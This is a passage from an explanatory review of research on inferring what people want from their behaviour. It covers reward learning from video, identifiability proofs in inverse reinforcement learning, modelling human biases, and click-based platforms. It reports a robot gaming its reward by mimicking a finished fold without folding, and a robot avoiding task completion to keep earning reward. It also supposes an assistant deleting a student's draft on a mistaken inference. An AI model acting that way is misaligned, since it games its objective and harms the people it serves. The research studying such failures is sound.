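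If a clip ends just after a person accidentally drops a mug, a method that treats the final frame as the goal will infer that the person wanted the mug broken and count every earlier frame as progress towards that. An inverse planner can attribute the breakage to chance if its model of the world allows for mugs slipping.

Abandoned attempts are even harder to interpret. If someone opens a cupboard, finds no mug and closes it again, the first and last frames are nearly identical, so the distance between them is close to zero. Measured by distance to the final frame, opening the cupboard looks like a move away from the goal. The mug doesn't appear in any frame, so a method that takes its goals from the video can't identify finding one as the goal, but an inverse planner could if "find a mug" was on its list of possible goals.

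Large video collections contain mostly successful attempts, so the rule is a reasonable approximation on average. But this also means a learner sees few failures. A robot that goes through the right motions and achieves nothing can look much like the successful people in the videos.

### Predicted motion as a preference

In a February 2026 study, Verghese and Atkeson use a prediction about the next frame instead of the time left. They collect first-person videos with a matching label, such as opening a microwave, and use existing software to find the relevant object and track points on it. They then train a network to predict where each point will be in the next frame, given the image, the points' current positions and the fraction of the task that has elapsed. They call this prediction a model of the demonstrators' preferences at each step.

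When a robot attempts the task, it earns a reward if the object moves in the predicted direction:

r_t = Σ_p max(cos(predicted movement of p, observed movement of p), 0).

The sum runs over the tracked points, and cos is 1 when the two directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they are opposed. A pause in a human video affects only the prediction at that moment, not the value of everything before it. Because the cosine ignores distance, a robot also doesn't lose reward for working more slowly than a person.

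For a real robot arm, the researchers first trained a policy to imitate 10 demonstrations given by remote control. The robot then practised for 100 attempts, or a little over an hour, and learned corrections to that policy using either the motion reward or *VIP*'s reward. They repeated each training run three times and tested each resulting policy on 20 attempts.

| Task | Cloned policy | After practice with the motion reward | After practice with *VIP*'s reward |
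|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

Practice with *VIP*'s reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run, it stopped picking up the corner of the cloth and moved its hand to where a successful fold would have ended. In an attempt at the microwave, it missed the handle and pulled back anyway. *VIP* still gave some reward for this, while the motion reward gave none because the door hadn't moved.

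The motion reward had one advantage in this comparison because the researchers trained a separate network for it on each task, whereas *VIP* is a single general network that takes a picture of the goal. They also did only three runs per task, and results for the microwave varied widely between runs. In simulation, with far more practice, the two rewards worked about equally well for opening a cabinet, but the motion reward was still better for the microwave.

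"Preference" here has a narrow meaning, much like "intent" in some of the robot studies described earlier. The network predicts how a microwave door usually moves when people open it. It has no information about why they want it open, and the task itself came from the label on the videos. The reward also didn't capture the wish to finish, which the people in the videos presumably had. In early tests, the robot avoided completing the task, because completion ended the attempt, and kept moving the object to collect more reward. To fix this, the researchers added a penalty for delay by hand, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step.

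## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

Inverse planning could put the chance that someone wanted a mug at 88% because the learner already knew the possible goals and how people choose actions. Without that knowledge, a longer recording may not help. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, theorists imagine a learner that knows exactly which action a person would take in every situation. They then ask whether only one reward function fits that behaviour. If so, the reward function is called identifiable.

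### Many rewards fit one policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the total discounted reward a person can expect from state s onwards if they follow their policy, π. The policy is optimal if, for every state s and every other action a,

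Σ_s' T(s' | s, π(s)) V(s') ≥ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) V(s').

In other words, no other action would lead anywhere better. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because V is then zero too. Usually, many other rewards also meet it. For example, someone who passes the window on the way to the cupboard may want only a mug, or may also enjoy the view.

If a person's choices vary, the learner has more to go on, because it knows how often they choose each action as well as which one they prefer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied demonstrators who maximise their reward plus a bonus for varied choices, as Zeng and colleagues also assumed. Let λ be the weight of that bonus. For any choice of numbers v(s), one for each state, they prove that exactly one reward function fits the policy and makes v(s) the value of being in state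 s:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) v(s').

The policy determines only the first term. The learner can use any v because a person's choice reveals the sum of the immediate reward and the rewards expected later, not how much each contributes. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains nk numbers. The policy determines n(k − 1) of them, leaving n free.

Suppose someone spends the evening moving between the sofa and the kitchen. Each minute, they are equally likely to choose either place for the next minute, wherever they are now. Take λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If v is 0 for both places, the person is indifferent. If v is 0 for the sofa and 10 for the kitchen, the formula gives the rewards in the last column. Both columns omit log 0.5, which would add the same amount to every entry.

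| Choice | Reward if they are indifferent | Reward if they want a snack |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the sofa | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Return to the sofa | 0 | 10 |

The snack-lover dislikes going to the kitchen but enjoys carrying a snack back. The snack is worth 10 to them, but it comes a minute later, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 when they decide whether to get up, exactly enough to cancel their dislike of the trip. The snack-lover would therefore behave the same way all evening as an indifferent person, but only the snack-lover would be glad if a robot fetched the snack.

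We could tell the indifferent person from the snack-lover by changing the discount rate or the surroundings. Suppose a taxi might arrive at any moment, so the person counts the next minute at only half weight. The indifferent person would still go to the kitchen half the time. For the snack-lover, the snack would count for only 5 against the chore's 9, so they would go only 1.8% of the time. If instead the kitchen door were jammed and the person knew it, the indifferent person would still try to go half the time, while the snack-lover would try about once in 8,000 minutes.

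Cao and colleagues prove that a person's policies under two discount rates, or in two environments, determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that the two cases differ enough to separate immediate rewards from later ones. The person must want the same things in both cases, and the learner must know λ, γ and the effects of every action. If the two cases are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

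A learner could also rule out the snack explanation by assuming that rewards depend only on where the person is, since the snack-lover gets different rewards for staying in the kitchen and for leaving it. But that assumption would also rule out any dislike of walking or opening stiff jars.

### Choosing surroundings that tell rewards apart

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about a person's rewards. More observation cannot remove representational ambiguity, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what an optimal person does. They consider this harmless, like stating a price in cents instead of dollars. They also include here the reward that is the same everywhere, which is compatible with any behaviour. More observation can remove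 experimental ambiguity, which remains when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some surroundings but not in those observed so far.

One example is an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest path to a square, x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little less. Rearranging the walls can show which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it values y and roughly how the two rewards compare.

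An experimenter who could make any action lead to any state would need few environments to learn what an agent wants. Amin and Singh's method first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states. Each environment can test many pairs at once and halve the number of candidates, first for the best state and then for the worst. The method then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best, that state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The number of environments needed grows logarithmically with the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

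Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. On average, the best method that used a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5.

The proofs require the same reward function in every environment. Online video shows many different kitchens, but usually with different people in them, who may want different things. The proofs also assume that the agent always acts optimally.

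### When the person may not be rational

A learner has to decide which of a person's actions are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. The learner knows the policy, π, and looks for a pair (p, R) that satisfies p(R) = π.

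For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, the policy could be that of someone who fetches a mug every morning, and the reward function that of a person who hates mugs. A planner that produces the mug-fetching policy whatever reward function it receives will produce it for this one too. The same construction works for any other policy and reward function, which proves the claim.

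The proof is short because it places no restriction on the planner. Watching the person in new surroundings doesn't help either, since π already specifies what they would do in every situation, and the planner reproduces all of it. The same behaviour may come from someone who likes mugs and is good at getting them, or from someone who hates mugs and is very bad at avoiding them.

Armstrong and Mindermann list three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person.

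| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful robot would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing it does matters to the person |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does the wrong thing |

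A robot that only has to imitate the person doesn't need to know which pair of reward function and planner is correct, because every pair that fits the person's behaviour predicts the same actions. It does need to know once it tries to do better than the person. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the robot adopts, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest shortfall possible.

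### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. The theory that a person wants a mug and sometimes forgets where the mugs are seems simpler than the theory that the person hates mugs but every morning makes exactly the mistakes that lead to getting one.

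But any pair that fits the person already contains their whole policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three degenerate pairs are barely longer than that program, which makes them close to the shortest pairs possible. The first, for example, needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward.

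Preferring simpler explanations also does not rule out the exact opposite of what the person wants. If the correct pair is (p, R), with planner p and reward function R, then −R produces the same policy when paired with a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before applying p. The program for this new pair is at most a few instructions longer.

This argument depends on the programming language. A language could use the single symbol "0" for the correct pair and require very long programs for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign need only short programs, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

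A more serious gap is that their proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are not much more complex than the correct one, not that they are simpler. If people choose actions by applying a planner to a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour might consist of those two parts. Small differences in length would then matter, because the usual simplicity rule halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit. If a degenerate pair needed 20 more bits than the correct one, the rule would favour the correct pair by about a million to one.

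Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to specify which actions count as mistakes and how large each mistake is, which the policy doesn't reveal. People themselves disagree about this. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers. If it is false, simplicity might exclude the degenerate pairs, but whether it also excluded the reversed reward would still depend on a few bits and the choice of language.

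Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the pair with zero reward among the simplest, and they sketch a proof that the same is true of the other two pairs if the planner has access to the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but they expect that other bad pairs would remain.

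Inferring goals may still work in practice. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's goals.

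Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one example, Alice holds a full house at poker, and only one unlikely hand could beat her. Her opponent, Bob, bets confidently, and she stays in. She may want money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that she will lose. These reward functions are exact opposites and lead to the same action, but Alice's reasoning relies on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. A researcher who could inspect the steps of her reasoning could tell which outcome she wanted, as long as they knew what each step represented.

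### When the person misjudges the results

A rational person can also act on false beliefs about what happened. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Observation to Intervention* that a learner can't always detect such beliefs from the person's choices alone.

They study someone who repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. The person keeps a range of beliefs about each option, draws a plausible success rate from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. This rule, Thompson sampling, makes them try everything at first and settle on whatever seems best. A person with a fixed perceptual bias perceives a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. If option k succeeds with probability μ_k, it seems to them to succeed with probability

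ν_k = u μ_k + v (1 − μ_k).

Suppose a commuter without a watch has two possible shortcuts. Shortcut A saves time on 80% of days and B on 40%. The commuter judges time poorly, so a shortcut seems to save time on only 30% of the days when it does (u = 0.3) and on 80% of the days when it doesn't (v = 0.8). A therefore seems to save time on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 40% of days, and B on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 60%. The commuter will come to prefer B, the worse route.

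Suppose another commuter judges time perfectly, in a town where A actually saves time on 40% of days and B on 60%. If both commuters start with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. After the same choice, they are equally likely to perceive a success, so they update their beliefs in the same way and their second choices have the same probabilities too. The same is true of every later choice, however long the record is. In simulations of several such pairs, including one with these values of u and v, classifiers trained to tell biased users from unbiased ones were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

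Both commuters want to save time, so the learner could know their goal and still give bad advice. If it took their choices at face value, it would recommend B to both. However, the theorem assumes that the learner doesn't see the results. In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, an observer who also knew the results could distinguish the two kinds of user. A video showing a clock at each end of the journey might therefore reveal the bias, although a log of the chosen routes could not.

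### Using forced failures to reveal bias

Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, in which what people perceive depends on what they already believe. In their version, the person always recognises a success, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failures for successes. They can get stuck with a bad option, because each failure they misread makes them more confident in it. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased users after 1,000 choices.

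An observer can expose this bias by making the person's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a person with strong confirmation bias misreads failures as successes and carries on. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the person starts out confident enough in the option, a finite run of failures can make the chance of a wrong diagnosis as small as the observer likes. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate biased from unbiased users almost completely when the observer also controlled which option they chose. When users chose freely and the observer only made the option fail, it took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had fewer failures because they soon switched.

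The same test can miss a fixed bias. Suppose a commuter overlooks half of the days when a shortcut saves time but never imagines a saving that didn't happen (v = 0). When the observer makes the shortcut fail, this commuter correctly perceives a failure, just as an unbiased one would, so forced failures don't help tell the two apart. If v is above zero, the biased commuter sometimes perceives a forced failure as a success, and the two no longer match exactly. Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how much this helps. Their proof that watching fails covers only fixed biases, so they also leave open whether a learner could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

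Nobody has tried the test on people. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive in real use, and write that observers should never fabricate results. A person may also persist after many failures because they correctly believe the option is usually good.

### What added assumptions can settle

The usual solution is to assume a particular planner. If a learner assumes that people usually choose the best action and make random errors at a known rate, it excludes the degenerate pairs and the reversed reward, but it still has to choose among the rewards in Cao and colleagues' family. Observing the same person in varied surroundings can narrow that family, perhaps to a single reward up to a constant. This helps only if the assumed planner is right, because the extra observations provide no independent check on which actions are mistakes.

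Assuming the wrong planner can lead to serious mistakes, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several results on this. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that assuming people err at random is guaranteed to lead to the right behaviour only if people choose the best action more often than any other. The next section covers cases where they don't. Joey Hong and colleagues showed that when actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the assumed planner can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

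Schwarzer and colleagues avoid choosing a planner by learning the link between behaviour and reward from examples. They train a network on tasks with known rewards, each with recordings of demonstrators' behaviour. Given several recordings and a state, the network predicts the reward for that state without needing action labels. They prove that, with unlimited data and a suitable network, its predictions converge on the average of the rewards consistent with the behaviour, weighted by their probability. A policy that maximises this average does as well, on average, as any policy can with the same evidence.

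The tests used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 training tasks. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and put it in a target position, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and three imitation methods scored zero or below. The method also worked well when demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the error was regular enough to reveal the right one.

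The method avoided the limit set by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the known rewards supplied information that behaviour alone does not contain. It needed a lot of that information. On a version of the pick-up task with misleading demonstrations, it scored 0.02 with 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states per task, and 0.78 with 1,280 tasks and 10,000 states per task. Some inferred rewards also had loopholes in situations the labelled states didn't cover.

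The demonstrators in these tests were computer programs, and the theorem requires new demonstrators to behave like those in the training data. That requirement is hard to meet with people because nobody has a list of their true rewards. Researchers could pay people to pursue a stated goal, much as OpenAI paid its Minecraft contractors, but someone paid to find diamonds may plan more carefully than someone playing for fun. A network trained on the paid players could then mistake a casual player's carelessness for a lack of interest in diamonds.

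### Acting without knowing the answer

A robot doesn't always need to know which reward is correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the evidence. Most existing methods pick one member of this set and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

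min_x max_r L(r, x).

Here r ranges over the feasible set, and L(r, x) is what the robot would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward.

The person with arthritis took the squeezy bottle of jam because the jar was hard to open. Their choice showed only that if they like the jam in the jar better, it is by less than 2 points. Suppose other evidence shows that if they like the jam in the bottle better, it is by at most 1 point. The robot then loses at most 1 point by bringing the jar but could lose almost 2 by bringing the bottle. If it has to pick one, it should bring the jar, even though the person always took the bottle.

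Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss, here 1 point, the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that use. This loss depends on the robot's task. Both explanations of the evening on the sofa lead to the same behaviour, so a robot that only has to copy the person loses nothing by picking the wrong explanation. But a robot that has to decide whether to fetch a snack could lose a lot.

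This approach protects the person only if the feasible set contains their true reward, so it still relies on assumptions about how they plan and perceive. With too few assumptions, the set becomes too large to be useful. If the person might prefer the jam in either container by up to 2 points, the robot could lose 2 points whichever one it brings. Lazzati and Metelli write that in such cases the robot needs more feedback, or its designers have to accept a weaker guarantee.

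## When do people's actions misrepresent what they want?

Most methods for inferring rewards assume that people usually choose what is best for them and otherwise slip at random. Random slips average out over a long recording, but systematic mistakes don't. Somebody who makes the same mistake every day can look like somebody who wants the result. How a method should correct for the mistake depends on why the person makes it.

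### Acting on a false belief

People's actions can misrepresent what they want when they act on false beliefs. Someone who walks to a closed café for lunch wrongly believes it is open. People can also be wrong about time and effort. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would conclude that the student misjudged the work. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to impatience instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so the student can write it again.

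False beliefs about physics have the same effect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. The players tended not to allow for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the pad. A learner that assumes they are skilled pilots would presumably guess that the pad is closer to the crash site than it really is.

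### Planning only a few steps ahead

Some people know the facts but don't think far enough ahead to use them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated this on a small frozen lake with holes in the ice and two rewards. A person who plans no more than four steps ahead heads for the nearer reward because they don't consider the farther one. A learner that assumes far-sighted planning with random mistakes will infer that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the other, although the person never compared them.

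Chan and colleagues tried eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the learner treated a systematic bias as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength.

A bias can make inference easier, though, if the learner has the right model. In a driving simulation, each driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward, so their driving revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability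 of about 25% for the far-sighted drivers, no better than guessing, and about 50% for the short-sighted ones.

Random slips can also help a learner infer what people want, since how often someone picks the jam they like less shows how strongly they prefer the other. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight types of irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, at some strength and given enough data. But the learner knew exactly how each simulated person was biased.

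### Giving in to temptation

People also make plans and abandon them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

In their main example, Alice sets out for lunch at a vegetarian café. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. A learner that judges only by where she ate would conclude she prefers doughnuts. But another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone there.

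Evans and colleagues explain Alice's route with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1 and the café is two steps beyond the doughnut shop. A doughnut gives Alice 8 points of pleasure at once and 6 points of regret one step later. The café gives her 3 points on arrival and 3 more a step later, so it is worth more in total, 6 points against 2.

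| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps before the shop | 8/7 − 6/8 = 0.39 | 3/9 + 3/10 = 0.63 |
| At the shop door | 8/1 − 6/2 = 5 | 3/3 + 3/4 = 1.75 |

Alice sets out for the café but changes her mind on the way. Discounting at a constant rate never causes such a reversal, because each step closer multiplies the value of both meals by the same factor. Alice is "naive", meaning she doesn't foresee the change. Beth, who has similar tastes but does foresee it, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Without a model of temptation, a learner would have to attribute Beth's detour to error or a liking for walks.

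Evans and colleagues' model computes how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience explains the route. If Alice knows about both branches, either her choices are very random, or she is naive and likes the café more, but not enough to resist the doughnuts. If she might not know about the nearer branch, she may simply have wanted a doughnut.

The researchers compared these inferences with people's. They told a group of 120 participants that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. This group rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding it as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth, had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and those explanations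 also scored higher under the model.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker make three outings. Two ended at the doughnut shop and one, by the long detour, at the café. A model that did not include temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. With a reported margin of 7 points, the 54% is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people tend to infer a preference for the café. It does suggest that they weren't just counting visits. Because the walker was fictional, the experiment measured whether the model agreed with people, not whether either was right.

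### Still finding out what they like

Someone new to films may watch a western, two comedies and a documentary before discovering that they love thrillers. Their early choices are experiments, so an observer that treats them as settled preferences will be wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer if it sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed them.

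They first assume only that the person improves. The person's regret after T choices is the enjoyment they have missed by not picking their favourite every time. A "no-regret" learner is someone whose total regret grows more slowly than T. For example, if each choice is a film worth between 0 and 1 and total regret is at most √T, the average loss is at most 0.1 per film after 100 films and 0.01 after 10,000. An observer can do almost as well by recommending whatever the person chose last, because being one step behind adds at most 1 to the total regret.

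But this observer may never learn how the person ranks everything else. Suppose two people pick a thriller every time, one who likes nothing else and one who likes all genres equally. Neither has any regret. Because their choices look the same, the observer's estimate must be far from the truth for at least one of them, however many films they watch. If the service lost its thrillers, the observer wouldn't know whether to suggest a comedy or cancel the subscription.

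A stronger assumption makes the whole ranking recoverable. Suppose the person picks each genre with a probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is their current estimate of how much they like it, and these estimates gradually become accurate. The observer can then compare two genres by how often the person chose them:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log(N_a / N_b).

With β = 1, someone who has watched twice as many thrillers as comedies likes thrillers more by about 0.69. The person's early experiments distort the counts, but less and less over time. If the person's own errors add up to no more than about √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T. This requires the observer to know β and the person to keep choosing every genre occasionally. The researchers proved these results mathematically but haven't tested them on people.

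### Choosing from a poor menu

A choice shows a preference only over the options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

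Suppose the robot starts out thinking a shopper is equally likely to want value or flashy packaging, and assumes that shoppers pick the packet they prefer 90% of the time. If the shopper buys the flashy packet once, flashy packaging becomes nine times as likely as value. After five identical trips, the odds are 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only the flashy packet each time, the odds would still be even, because the shopper would have bought it either way.

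Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes with simulated people crossing grids that contained lava. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these was long and touched lava. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points, and the robot's inferences were so poor that its own route scored 0.67 points lower than it would have if the robot had known which routes the person considered.

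In tests with randomly chosen lists of options, the mistake typically did no harm, because it often didn't change what the robot did. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the harm and benefit cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. The worst results came when the best option was on the robot's list but not the person's, and each list also contained options that the other lacked. In the extreme case, the robot treated the person's choice as the worst one available and inferred the opposite of what they wanted.

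People's behaviour can also fail to show preferences they aren't paying attention to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and keeps the mug clear of a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The demonstration would make the laptop look important and the person unimportant.

### What a wrong model costs

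No model of human behaviour will get all of these mechanisms right, so it matters how quickly small faults in the model become large errors about what people want. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show which faults are harmless when a learner has unlimited data. No fault is harmless if the learner assumes that people choose perfectly. If it assumes that people are exponentially more likely to take better actions, it can have the wrong β and still rank all courses of action correctly. Even to find just the best course of action, this learner needs people to choose the best action more often than any other, which Alice at the shop door doesn't do.

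None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the learner is wrong about how quickly people discount the future or about what their actions do. The two people who spent the evening between the sofa and the kitchen behaved identically at only one discount rate, so a learner with the wrong rate can wrongly treat them as interchangeable. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity to the discount rate surprising and noted that researchers usually choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

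That analysis required the inferred reward to be exactly right about the best course of action or the full ranking, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a roughly correct answer. In their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the size of the error and reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild faults in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

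Hong and colleagues are more hopeful. Their proof that a tiny fault can cause a huge error relies on an imaginary person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions that the learner happened to record. For better-behaved people, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person.

The second error compares the real and assumed probabilities of each action in the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person turn away from it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

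In their Lunar Lander test, the error in the pad's inferred position shrank steadily as the learner's model of the players improved. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The learner had to infer only one number, the pad's position. The "true" player was a policy trained to imitate all 10 people's games, and the improving models were mixtures of that policy and a near-perfect pilot, so each improvement brought the model directly closer to the true player. In practice, improving a model may fix one bias and leave another.

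Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Suppose a person's reward is 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee, and a robot infers the reverse. The numbers are almost the same, but a robot that maximised the inferred reward would always bring the person coffee. A small numerical error therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Hong and colleagues' result still gives a reason to improve models of people, but it doesn't show that a robot can safely act on the inferred reward.

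### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a model of how a demonstrator plans by training a neural network to imitate that planning. Because different combinations of planner and reward can produce the same behaviour, they added information in one of two ways. The first method trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for another 1,000. The second used no known rewards, but assumed that demonstrators are close to rational and so began with a network trained to plan perfectly.

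The experiment used 12 simulated demonstrators on grids of 14 by 14 squares. Six always took the action that seemed best to them. One of these was fully rational, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, prone to temptation they foresaw, or prone to temptation they didn't foresee. The remaining six were the same but also made random slips. The table shows the average share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner collected using the rewards inferred from each group.

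| How the learner models the demonstrator | Without random slips | With random slips | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choice | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes random slips | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learns the bias, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner with a fixed assumption | 96% | 48% | 72% |

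Learning the bias was safer when the learner didn't know what kind of demonstrator it had. But the networks planned imprecisely, and when the demonstrators made no random slips, an exact planner did better even though its assumption was wrong for most of the demonstrators. Shah and colleagues concluded that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their conclusion holds only for the demonstrators without slips, since the exact planner collected just 9% of the reward with two of the others. The second method also depended on assuming that demonstrators were nearly rational. Without that assumption, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, at 3% of the maximum or less.

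Better networks have since reduced the imprecision. Schwarzer and colleagues came close to the maximum score on this benchmark, though their method also needs examples with known rewards.

### When platforms learn from clicks

Online platforms watch behaviour on a larger scale than any robotics project, and many rank posts by how likely users are to click, reply or keep watching. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive side and a deliberate side. After each item, the impulsive side may carry the user straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the deliberate side decides whether to leave.

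Suppose each video has a 90% chance of triggering the impulse to watch another, and the user's deliberate side would choose to leave whenever the impulse is absent. The user will watch 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 videos on average. If the platform makes its videos harder to resist and the chance rises to 95%, the average doubles to 20, even though the user doesn't want to stay any more than before. A platform that treats viewing time as a measure of preference would count this as an improvement. Longer visits can also mean that the videos got better, so viewing time alone doesn't show whether videos became better or just harder to resist.

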